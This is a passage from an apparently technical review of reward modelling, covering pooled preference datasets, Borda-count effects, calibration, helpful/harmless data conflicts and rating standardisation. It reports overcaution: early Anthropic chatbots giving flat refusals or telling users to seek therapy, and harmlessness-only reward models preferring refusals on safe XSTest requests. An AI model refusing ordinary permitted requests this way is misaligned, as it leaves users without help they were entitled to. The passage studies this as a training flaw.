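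With the larger of the two model sizes tested, the version without averages had the highest pair accuracy on 1,123 new prompts, at 76.1% against 75.3% for the version with correct averages. But when each version selected its top 30% of responses across all the prompts, the selections of the version without averages had a mean rating 0.118 points lower. In a similar experiment on HelpSteer2 pairs, a standard Bradley-Terry model's selections were 0.180 points worse than those of a model trained with correct averages. Pair accuracy doesn't measure this weakness because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

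In practice, the constants that reward models learn are not completely arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski adjusted the scores of six published reward models by subtracting the average score of reference responses to the same prompt, which removed most of the differences between prompts. This preserved the order of the responses to every prompt but lowered the mean rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six had been trained only on preference pairs. Presumably they had learned features of good answers that apply to many prompts, which made their scores somewhat comparable across prompts even though the loss didn't require it.

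The same score may not mean the same thing on another dataset. For five of the six models, a score threshold that kept 30% of responses on one part of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60% on HelpSteer2. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts also accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in the models' scores but almost none of the variation in the human ratings. A developer who filters a mixture of datasets by raw score could therefore select responses for their source rather than their quality. It is unclear how much this harms the final language model. A preliminary test of models trained on the filtered data found no difference.

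Comparisons also can't separate the unit of reward from the amount of noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry model. Every response has a fixed true reward, each annotator adds a personal error to it, and the annotator picks whichever response then comes out higher. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution with spread $k$, then

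$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{k}\right)$$

Doubling both the true gap and the spread leaves every choice probability unchanged. Training sets $k$ to 1, which expresses all rewards in units of the annotators' noise. This is harmless when all the labels have the same spread, but the careful and hurried groups' labels have different spreads, which is why the same difference in quality came out as 2.20 for cooking and 0.41 for law.

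*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows how bad the ambiguity can get if annotators' attention varies from pair to pair and they fall back on defaults, such as picking the longer answer. The gap of 0.41 might come from a true gap of 2.20 if annotators gave the pair only 18% of their full attention. Or the responses might be equally good, and the default might produce the whole gap. Any proposed rewards can fit the labels perfectly when combined with some set of defaults, so neither a larger model nor more labels of the same kind can identify the true rewards. If you assume that there are no defaults, an uneven split shows which response is better, but not by how much. To set the unit of reward, a developer needs outside information, such as anchor responses that every group rates.

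The same difficulty arises when no labels connect two topics. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where 1.7 million comparisons covered about 130 language models, so each model had been compared with many others. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. A reward model can still work because it learns from features that many responses share, but *ResponseRank* points out that this makes scores comparable only between responses or features connected by similar training comparisons. If the careful group labelled some of the legal questions too, the developer could find out whether the small gap on law came from the annotators or the responses. Sun and colleagues also suggest asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, which would help connect the prompts directly.

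### Pooling as a voting rule

With only two responses, the one preferred in more labels gets the higher score. With three or more, a single score for each response may not be able to match all the pooled shares at once. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. They prove that a reward model trained on such labels ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another response from the set.

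The proof is short. Where the loss is lowest, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response equals the response's actual average win rate:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma(r_y - r_z)$$

The right-hand side increases with $r_y$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation through Bradley and Terry's original paper to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

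The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random from the possible responses, and a model that can give any response any score. Real datasets often have only two responses per prompt, so the theorem describes an ideal case that real reward models can only approximate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses, here called X, Y and Z.

| Response | Value to annotators | Average value | Borda count |
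|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of them, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Y | 3 for 90% of them, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

X has the highest average value, and 60% of annotators prefer it to either alternative. But the reward model gives Y the highest score, because annotators choose Y over Z 90% of the time. Solving the equation for this example gives Y a score about 0.15 higher than X's, so the reward model predicts that annotators will choose X over Y 46% of the time, instead of the actual 60%.

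If you remove Z, X wins. So adding a dataset can reverse the order of two responses by introducing a third, even if the new annotators have the same preferences as the old ones. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates have a similar effect, and these are common because language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. The result also depends on how developers process the labels before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that if developers replace the labels for each pair with a single majority vote, the rule becomes the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests a response wins. X wins both of its contests, so it comes first.

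Annotators can exploit the Borda count too. If the 60% who love X falsely said they preferred Z to Y, Y's count would fall from 0.60 to 0.40 and X would win. This is a particular concern for datasets that anyone can contribute to.

Borda count isn't necessarily a bad way to combine preferences, since it favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that it rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues worry more about minorities with a lot at stake. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of these users would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns not to mention the grants, even though the students who need them lose far more than the others gain.

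A developer might prefer to rank responses by their average value, as regression on honest ratings would. Pooled comparisons give the same ranking if the hidden differences between annotators act like random noise that is independent and equally large for every response, but not in general. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the rest. The labels split evenly, although B is better on average. They would also split evenly if B were worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, but B would then be worse on average. No algorithm can distinguish these cases from comparisons alone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

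Asking each person more often doesn't fully solve the problem. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that for any fixed number of repeats, two populations can produce identical labels but have opposite rankings by average value.

### Recovering the groups from their labels

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that a developer cannot, in general, recover the groups hidden by pooling if each annotator labels only one preference pair. In the paper's model, an annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and the weights vary from person to person. If half of the annotators like formality and the other half dislike it equally strongly, every comparison between a more and a less formal response will split evenly,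 just as if nobody cared about formality.

Asking people to pick the best of three responses can separate these possibilities. Suppose the choices are formal, neutral and casual, half the annotators prefer each direction, and each annotator's reward rises by 3 for every step in their preferred direction. About 48% will choose the formal response, 48% the casual one and 5% the neutral one. If nobody cares about formality, a third will choose each response. Chidambaram and colleagues adapt a theorem from econometrics under which choices among three or more options are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, even with one choice per annotator.

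The theorem assumes that the reward is linear in features the developer already knows, that those features vary enough and independently of who is answering, that very extreme weights are rare, and that there are infinitely many annotators. Information that is sufficient in theory may also be hard to use. In a simulation with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, choices among three options raised accuracy for the opposite types only from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. Training on the true types gave 76.0% and 77.3%.

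Three options also aren't enough without the assumption about features. In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, and let each type give any score to any response. They adapt an earlier proof that $k$ types can be impossible to identify from rankings of $2k - 1$ or fewer responses, so two types can require rankings of four. For example, suppose half the annotators rank four responses ABCD and half rank them BADC. If each person ranks only three of the responses, the results look the same as if the annotators were split evenly between ABDC and BACD. The developer can see that people disagree about A and B and about C and D, but not whether the people who prefer A also prefer C.

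*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) finds a related limit under a different model of choice, in which rewards follow a normal distribution across the population. Pairwise comparisons can't reveal how the rewards of different responses are correlated, so the paper proposes asking annotators to pick the best of three responses instead.

The other option is to collect many varied pairs from each person and keep the codes that link that person's pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this can identify an individual's weights, but the number of pairs has to grow with the number of features. A realistic reward model has thousands of features, far more than the number of comparisons a typical annotator made in PRISM or Community Alignment.

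### When outside labels reduce the error

The examples so far show how pooling can distort what a reward model learns. But a small trusted dataset gives unreliable estimates, so adding an outside dataset that is slightly wrong may still improve them. A simple calculation shows when the improvement outweighs the distortion.

Suppose the developer wants to estimate a single number, such as how often the target annotators choose the longer of two responses. There are $n_1$ labels from the target annotators and $n_2$ from outsiders. Each label has noise variance $s^2$, and the outsiders' true average differs from the target's by $d$. Using only the target labels, the expected squared error is $s^2/n_1$. Pooling all the labels reduces the noise but adds a bias:

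$$\text{pooled error} = \frac{s^2}{n_1+n_2} + \left(\frac{n_2\, d}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2$$

Pooling gives the smaller error when

$$d^2 < s^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

$s$ is about 0.5 for choices that split roughly evenly. The table applies the condition to 10,000 outside labels, assuming the outsiders' average is off by 3 percentage points. The errors are root-mean-square errors, in percentage points.

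| Target labels | Largest bias at which pooling helps | Error from target labels alone | Error after pooling, with a bias of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The same outside data cuts the error by 40% for a developer with 100 target labels and triples it for one with 10,000. Adding more outside labels wouldn't solve the second developer's problem, because they reduce the noise but not the bias.

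Checking whether the two datasets differ often fails to detect a harmful bias. The right-hand side of the condition is also the variance of the measured difference between the two averages, so a bias just large enough to make pooling harmful is only one standard error. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level would detect it about 17% of the time. When the outside dataset is much larger, a bias twice that size doubles the error, and the test would still miss it about half the time.

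A reward model estimates many things at once, and the bias differs among them. Suppose that PRISM's annotators are the target and Arena is the outside dataset. In the trait scores from *Feedback Forensics*, PRISM's annotators chose the more verbose response about 64% of the time and Arena's voters 58%, so Arena's labels would improve the estimate only if the developer had fewer than about 77 relevant pairs from PRISM. When one response was a refusal, PRISM's annotators chose it about 34% of the time and Arena's voters 13%, so Arena's labels would help only if the developer had fewer than about five such pairs from PRISM. These thresholds are rough because the prompts also differ between the datasets and the calculation weights every label equally. But they suggest that a developer should check whether outside labels would help for each important kind of behaviour separately, counting only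 the relevant pairs.

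## Experiments that compare pooled and separate training

Experiments that compare training on a mixture of datasets with training on each one separately find that pooling sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. This is expected if outside labels help when a dataset is small and hurt when they conflict with it, but the results are hard to interpret because mixing datasets changes several things at once. A pooled reward model is trained on more labels, some of which may conflict, and must handle more kinds of prompt with the same number of parameters.

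### Five datasets in one reward model

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct comparison in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*. They treated the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF as two datasets and added three more: OASST1, from the OpenAssistant project; WebGPT, which compares answers a model wrote using a web browser; and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. They trained a separate reward model on each dataset and another on all five combined, then tested both kinds on held-out pairs from each dataset. They did this with two Pythia models and two Llama 2 models, all from 2023 and weak by today's standards.

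The table gives the pooled model's pair accuracy minus that of the model trained only on the dataset in question, in percentage points.

| Base model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | OASST1 | WebGPT | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | −2.8 | −4.5 | −2.3 | +0.3 | −5.1 | −2.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | −1.6 | −4.1 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.0 | −2.1 | +1.0 | +4.9 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
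| Llama 2 13B | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +4.9 | −1.6 | +0.1 |

Pooling lowered the smallest model's accuracy on four of the five datasets but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three. Two of those gains amount to only about a dozen test pairs each, and both become losses at 13 billion parameters. Only the WebGPT gain is both large and repeated at another model size.

WebGPT probably gained from pooling because it has so few labels. It is the smallest of the datasets, with 17,106 training pairs. When Zeng and colleagues trained on WebGPT alone, the 7B and 13B models both reached 67.1% accuracy, so using a larger model didn't help. With the other datasets added, both reached 72.0%. But OASST1 is nearly as small, at 18,165 pairs, and pooling slightly lowered its accuracy at 13B. Adding labels doesn't help a small dataset if they are misleading or irrelevant to it.

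The design can't separate the effect of having more labels from the effect of having more varied ones. Zeng and colleagues drew about 40,000 pairs from each dataset, repeating pairs from the smaller ones, so the pooled model trained on about 200,000. They don't report results for a pooled model trained on 40,000 pairs in total, which would have shown the effect of mixing datasets with the same amount of training.

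It's also unclear how much of the improvement in the lower rows comes from model size. The loss on harmlessness shrinks steadily from 4.5 points to 0.9, as you would expect if larger models can learn both standards better. But the table switches from Pythia to Llama 2 halfway down, and Llama 2 was pretrained much more extensively. Within the Llama 2 family, the average benefit of pooling falls as the model grows.

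Zeng and colleagues also tried averaging the scores of the five separate models, which gave an average accuracy of only 58.2% at 7B and 53.4% at 13B. They take this as evidence that the datasets' preferences conflict. Differences in scale could also explain part of the low accuracy, because the separate models' scores had very different spreads. In a plain average, the model with the widest spread has the most influence, even on prompts unlike any it trained on.

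### What accuracy misses

Zeng and colleagues measured probability calibration as well, using expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, you sort the test pairs into ten bins according to the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own choice. In each bin, you compare the average confidence with the share of pairs the model got right. ECE is the average difference, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

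$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Suppose a reward model is 60% confident about 600 pairs and 90% confident about 400. If it gets 60% of the first group right and 80% of the second, its ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

Pooling made ECE worse at every model size.

| Base model | Separate training | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|
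| Pythia 1.4B | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.028 | 0.056 |

Pair accuracy doesn't show this damage. If a model gives every pair a reward gap of 0.85, its confidence is 0.70, and if it is right 70% of the time, its ECE is 0. Doubling all the gaps raises its confidence to about 0.85 and its ECE to about 0.15 without changing any of its choices. At 7B, pooling would have looked like a small improvement to a developer who checked only accuracy, because it raised average accuracy by 0.7 points, but it also raised ECE by 71%.

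In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, pooling harmed calibration more at 13B than at 7B. The pooled model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly between the two sizes, but the separate models' ECE fell by more. They nonetheless conclude that larger models suffer less from mixed preferences, partly because the pooled model improved. The harm also varied between datasets. At 7B, pooling raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.018 on helpfulness and from 0.023 to 0.039 on harmlessness, but it improved calibration in two of the Pythia models' four comparisons on these datasets.

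The cause is also uncertain. Zeng and colleagues attribute it to extreme scores, but in five of the six comparisons they report, the most extreme positive gaps were smaller after pooling than after separate training. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the pooled models may have been underconfident.

One experiment tested whether a reward model's calibration affects the final chatbot. Reward models picked the best of four responses from Alpaca-7B, and Alpaca was then trained on the winners. A pooled model that reweighted the datasets during training had half the expected calibration error (ECE) of an ordinary pooled model on helpfulness and harmlessness, with almost the same accuracy. GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained with the reweighted model 45% of the time and the one trained with the ordinary model 32% of the time. However, picking the best of four uses only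 the order of the scores, which can stay the same when calibration changes. The better calibration was therefore probably a sign of some other improvement. Calibration would matter more directly in reinforcement learning, which also uses the size of the scores.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Earlier experiments examined the conflict between the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, which crowdworkers labelled under opposed instructions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers trained reward models on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Each mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, and the models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

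Models trained on only the helpfulness data or only the harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other. A shortage of labels or a lack of capacity can't explain this, because a model that had learned nothing would get about 50%. The models had learned patterns that led them to prefer the wrong response in the other dataset. The response that does what the user asks tends to win in the helpfulness data but lose in the harmlessness data, where users ask for help with things like robbing a bank.

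Mixed training produced models that handled both parts, and the larger ones were much less sensitive to the proportions. In a related test, the researchers kept all the data but multiplied the weight of the harmlessness part by ten. Helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one. The researchers suggest that large models are better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, which fits Siththaranjan and colleagues' finding that reward models tell the two parts apart by their prompts. If two datasets had opposed standards but similar prompts, even a large model would have no basis for distinguishing them.

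Mixing did no harm when the standards didn't conflict. The researchers added OpenAI's summary comparisons to the helpfulness and harmlessness data, and large reward models did as well on each as models trained separately. Including the same summary data lowered Pythia 1.4B's score by 5.1 points in Zeng and colleagues' mixture, so the model's limited capacity probably caused that loss. *Visual-ERM* (2026) reports a similar result for a reward model that judges visual tasks. Training on charts, tables and vector drawings together gave the best overall performance, apparently because the three kinds of data share many types of error.

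High accuracy on both parts still didn't guarantee a good assistant. Early in the project, many of Anthropic's chatbots gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The researchers blame their data collection. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response and continued the conversation from there, so the model could learn what to avoid but had few examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. A flat refusal was enough for a high score and was easier to learn than being helpful. Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem.

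In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) repeated the comparison on small models. Their mixed models did worse than either kind of separate model, even though they had more data because they trained on all the labels from both parts. For SmolLM2, a family of small models from 2025, mixing lowered performance by 6.0 points at 135 million parameters, 4.0 at 360 million and 1.0 at 1.7 billion. For the much older GPT-2, the drops were 4.8, 3.5 and 5.9 points from the smallest model to the largest, with no clear trend, although the largest model's results varied a lot between runs. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 lost about as little as Llama 2 13B did on the same two datasets. This suggests that better pretraining can make up for a smaller size, and that the drops measured on older models overstate the drop for a current model of the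 same size.

Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise how much the mixed models lose, but their results on XSTest, a safety benchmark, are good evidence for mixing. XSTest includes dangerous requests, where the refusal should score higher than the answer, and safe requests that only sound dangerous, where the answer should score higher.

| Training data | Correct on dangerous requests | Correct on safe requests |
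|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 99% | 6% |
| Helpfulness only | 12% | 91% |
| Both | 86% | 64% |

One of the separate models nearly always scores the refusal higher and the other nearly always scores the answer higher, so each averages about 50% across the two kinds of request. The mixed model averages 75%. If the target standard is to refuse only dangerous requests, pooling brought the reward model much closer to it than training on either dataset alone did.

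Tanwar and Atanasova's main measure of loss, behavioural retention, hides this. It is the share of test cases solved by at least one of the separate models that the mixed model also solves, and it averages 62% on safety tasks. But when one separate model always refuses and the other always complies, at least one of them is right on every case, so a single model could match them only by deciding perfectly when to refuse.

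The researchers also looked for the conflict inside the networks. The separately trained helpful and harmless models shared about half of their most active neurons, compared with 30% expected by chance. The researchers then copied the activity of these shared neurons into the mixed model, first from the helpful model and then from the harmless one. On safety tasks, the two changes usually moved accuracy in opposite directions, which didn't happen with random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, there was hardly any pattern. So the two standards seem to make conflicting use of the same part of the network, but mainly on safety tasks.

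### Datasets with the same goal

Two datasets that both aim at helpfulness can still be poor substitutes for each other. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models on one dataset and tested them on others with the same broad goal. The helpfulness datasets were the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3, and UltraFeedback, which has AI-written labels. The harmlessness datasets were the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, and RAIL.

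The study is mainly about training on labels from a weaker model, but it includes models trained on the original labels for comparison. Its figures imply that these comparison models scored about 5 points lower on a new dataset than models trained on that dataset directly, so the differences between datasets still matter for more capable models. Le and colleagues didn't train on mixtures, so their results don't show how much of the 5 points pooling would recover. They also acknowledge that prompts, response styles and labelling rules changed together. Pooling would probably fix the loss if unfamiliar prompts caused most of it, because the model would see both kinds of prompt in training, but not if the annotators wanted different things from similar responses.

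### Pairs that split the annotators

Pooling also happens within a dataset whenever several people label the same pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied such pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They used every annotator's label and included the divisive pairs that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose opposite winners, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

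To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a taxonomy of ten causes in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
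| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or nonsense in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not annotator error. Their taxonomy is useful for seeing what people might disagree about, but it can't support that conclusion because it has no category for careless labels. Its "errors" are errors in the responses. They also don't compare these pairs with pairs on which everyone agreed. Nearly every MultiPref pair in the *Feedback Forensics* comparison differed in verbosity, so almost any disagreement could be attributed to length. Asking the same annotators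 again, as Saravanan and colleagues propose, would be a better test.

In the second half of the study, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward gaps shrink where annotators disagree, as the log-odds formula predicts. They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label separately. Training on every label made the models less confident even on pairs where annotators agreed. On those pairs, the average probability a model gave its preferred response fell from 0.79 with majority labels to 0.67 with all labels on MultiPref, and from 0.75 to 0.72 on HelpSteer2.

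The models were bad at identifying which pairs divided annotators. A model that could do this would usually give a divisive pair a smaller reward gap than a pair that wasn't divisive. These models did so only 44 to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and training on every label didn't help. Two much larger published reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, did so 49% and 40% of the time on MultiPref. These results don't suggest that limited capacity was the problem, though neither larger model had been trained on MultiPref.

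The formula describes a pair with many labels. On a new pair, the model must predict the split from the text. After training on roughly 10,000 pairs with a few labels each, it has apparently learned which features annotators like on average but not which features divide them. The text does contain some clues about disagreement. The researchers trained a model to predict both an average reward and how much that reward varies between people, and it identified the divisive pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, with no loss of pair accuracy.

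## Putting ratings on a common scale

Some disagreement between annotators comes only from how they use the rating scale, and arithmetic can remove part of it. Suppose two raters judge quality identically, but one keeps every score between 60 and 80 while the other uses the full range from 0 to 100. For a response of quality $q$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the narrow rater gives $60 + 20q$ and the wide rater gives $100q$. Each of them rates two of the following four responses.

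| Response | Quality | Rater | Raw score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | Narrow | 64 | −1.2 |
| Q | 0.6 | Wide | 60 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.8 | Wide | 80 | 1.2 |
| S | 0.9 | Narrow | 78 | 1.6 |

Pooling the raw scores wrongly ranks P above Q and R above S. The narrow rater's scores are too high for poor responses and too low for very good ones, so subtracting a constant can't correct both errors.

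How much this harms a reward model trained on ratings depends on which rater scores which responses. If the developer assigns responses to the two raters at random, the average score for a response of quality $q$ is $30 + 60q$, which rises with quality. With enough ratings, the model would learn the right order, and the difference in scale would only add noise. But if the narrow rater gets all the legal questions, the model will learn to give legal answers nearly the same score, with even terrible ones getting 60.

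### Standardising each rater's scores

The usual correction is to subtract each rater's mean and divide by that rater's standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean}_j}{\text{sd}_j}$$

The last column of the table does this, assuming that both raters saw responses with an average quality of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The narrow rater's scores then have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, and the wide rater's have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. The four responses come out in the right order.

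Machine translation researchers have a lot of experience with this correction. In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues asked crowdworkers to score translations one at a time on a 100-point scale, because choosing the better of two translations doesn't record how much better it is. They let workers score in their own way and checked only that each worker was consistent. The results matched the official system rankings for Spanish and English and cost about $40 per system. WMT, an annual competition between translation systems, adopted 0–100 scores in 2017 and ranked systems by their average standardised score.

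Standardising works only if the raters saw material of about the same quality. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, gives a small example. In a batch of translations scored 25, 50, 50 and 75, a score of 50 becomes 0 after standardising. In a batch scored 0, 25, 50 and 75 it becomes 0.39, and in one scored 25, 50, 75 and 100 it becomes −0.39. This adjustment is appropriate if the raters differ in harshness, but if they are equally strict and the batches differ in quality, it gives equally good translations different scores. Similarly, if one annotator rates the answers of an early, weak chatbot and another rates those of its successor, both sets of ratings will average zero after standardising, which hides the improvement.

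WMT had this problem when it changed how it showed translations to annotators. In the older format, nearly every batch contained sentences from every competing system. From 2019, many annotators saw passages of whole documents. In one competition that Knowles examined, some systems shared fewer than half of their batches with a particular rival. Knowles deleted the lowest-ranked system from each competition and recalculated the scores. If standardising removed only the differences between annotators, the remaining systems should have kept their order. The order changed in 18 of 25 competitions with document context and in 4 of 21 without it. When Knowles deleted the top system instead, the order changed in 17 of the 25 and none of the 21.

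Many of these changes swapped nearly tied systems, but some were more serious. In the 2020 English–German competition, Knowles lowered only the scores of the human translations that annotators had rated alongside the machine ones. One machine system was then significantly better than another, significantly worse, or not significantly different, depending on the size of the reduction.

Standardising also needs plenty of ratings from each person. If a rater's scores have a standard deviation of 20 and only four are available, their mean has a standard error of 10 points, and the estimated standard deviation is typically off by around 40%. Dividing by such an estimate can distort the scale more than not rescaling at all. Standardising also requires knowing which annotator gave each rating, which rules out HelpSteer2.

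### Telling a harsh rater from a bad batch

Suppose one rater's scores average 45 and another's average 65. If they rated different responses, the first rater may be harsher or may have seen worse responses, and you can't tell which from the scores alone. If both also rated the same ten responses and the first rater's scores for those were 20 points lower, harsher scoring explains the gap. Shared items like these are often called anchors.

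In 2022, WMT collected such items by asking annotators in six language pairs to score a common set of up to 100 sentences in addition to their other work. Knowles and Lo (2024) found in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* that the annotators used the scale in very different ways, although they had scored the same sentences in the same order. For English–Japanese, one annotator never gave less than 52, while most of the others gave some scores below 25. Another used only 13 different scores, nearly all close to marks on the slider.

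Standardising can correct for a high average or a narrow range, but it doesn't change the shape of the distribution. One annotator gave all 100 sentences a score between 83 and 87. The standard deviation of those scores is about 0.8, so a one-point difference, which may be only about six pixels on the screen, becomes 1.3 standard deviations after standardising. For an annotator whose scores have a standard deviation of 25, a difference of 32 points would have the same effect.

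The annotators also disagreed about which translations were better, and rescaling cannot fix that. For English–Japanese, the rank correlation between two annotators' scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.69, with a median of 0.25. The annotator who never scored below 52 had a correlation close to zero or negative with at least three colleagues. Standardising is meant for scores confined to a narrow range like this, but here it would give them a normal spread, and therefore more influence on the average, without improving their agreement with the others.

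Knowles and Lo recommend calculating each annotator's mean and standard deviation from the shared items and applying them to all of that annotator's scores. Because the shared items are the same for everyone, any differences in those figures come from the annotators. This also avoids standardising each batch separately, as WMT sometimes did, which can turn the same annotator's raw score of 70 into different standardised scores in different batches. For some annotators, the rank correlation between their raw and standardised scores fell as low as 0.76.

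A given number of shared items takes up more of an annotator's work when they rate fewer other items. The median English–Chinese annotator scored 3,600 further sentences, so 100 shared ones took up less than 3% of the work. For English–Japanese, the median was 800, and the shared sentences took up 11%. Most PRISM participants gave far fewer ratings than that, so they could only have rated a handful of shared items. A small set has to be chosen carefully. Knowles and Lo suggest including very good and very bad examples, because without them the set can't show how annotators use the ends of the scale.

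### Keeping only the rankings

Another way to avoid differences in scale is to discard the numbers and keep only the order in which each rater put the items. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that the numbers can provide useful information beyond the order even when nothing is known about the raters' scales, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. They assume only that each rater gives better items higher scores, so one person's 2 may be another's 1 while the first person's 3 is the other's 9.

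In Wang and Shah's simplest case, two raters each score one of two items, and chance decides who gets which. Nobody has compared the items, so a method that uses only rankings can do no better than guessing. Picking the item with the higher score isn't guaranteed to do better either. If one rater's scores are always above the other's, this rule always picks that rater's item, which is the better one only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule can guarantee better results than guessing. Collecting more scores for each item and comparing the averages doesn't help, because every additional rater brings another unknown scale.

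A rule that includes some randomness does have the guarantee. If $g$ is the difference between the two scores, pick the higher-scoring item with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{1+g}\right)$$

Suppose the items are worth 0.9 and 0.2, the first rater reports these values exactly, and the second, more lenient rater adds 1 to everything. If the lenient rater gets the better item, the scores are 1.9 and 0.2, and the rule picks the better item 81% of the time. If the lenient rater gets the worse item, the scores are 0.9 and 1.2, and the rule is right only 38% of the time. The average is 60%. The rule works because the gap is larger when the lenient rater has the better item, so a large gap is stronger evidence even if you don't know which rater is lenient.

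Wang and Shah extend the result to ranking many items when each rater scores two of them. Using the scores always beats the best method that uses only the rankings. Converting ratings to preference pairs therefore discards useful information, even if the developer knows nothing about the annotators' scales.

The amount of information may be small, though. In a simulation of the two-item case, one version of the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing when one rater was biased. When both raters reported the true values, it made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, although picking the higher score would have been right every time. A developer who has items that both raters scored, or other evidence about the raters' scales, can do much better by using that evidence.

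Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowdsourcing tasks, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings and rankings are easier to give. Many preference labels come from tasks like that. HelpSteer2 showed that comparisons can also reveal preferences between responses that people rate equally. So the theorem supports keeping existing ratings, but only weakly supports collecting ratings instead of comparisons.

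### Slopes, offsets and shrinkage

With few ratings per person, there is a compromise between giving everyone the same scale and estimating each person's scale separately. Shrinkage pulls the estimate for each rater towards the population average, and pulls harder when the rater gave few ratings. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies this old statistical idea to reward models. (The title stands for "per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage".)

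PRISM's participants held their own conversations, so they have no shared items. Raj uses a reward model's scores as the common yardstick instead. The first step is to train one reward model on everyone's preference pairs, in this case a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The second is to fit a straight line for each rater $j$ that predicts the rater's own 0–100 ratings from the reward model's scores:

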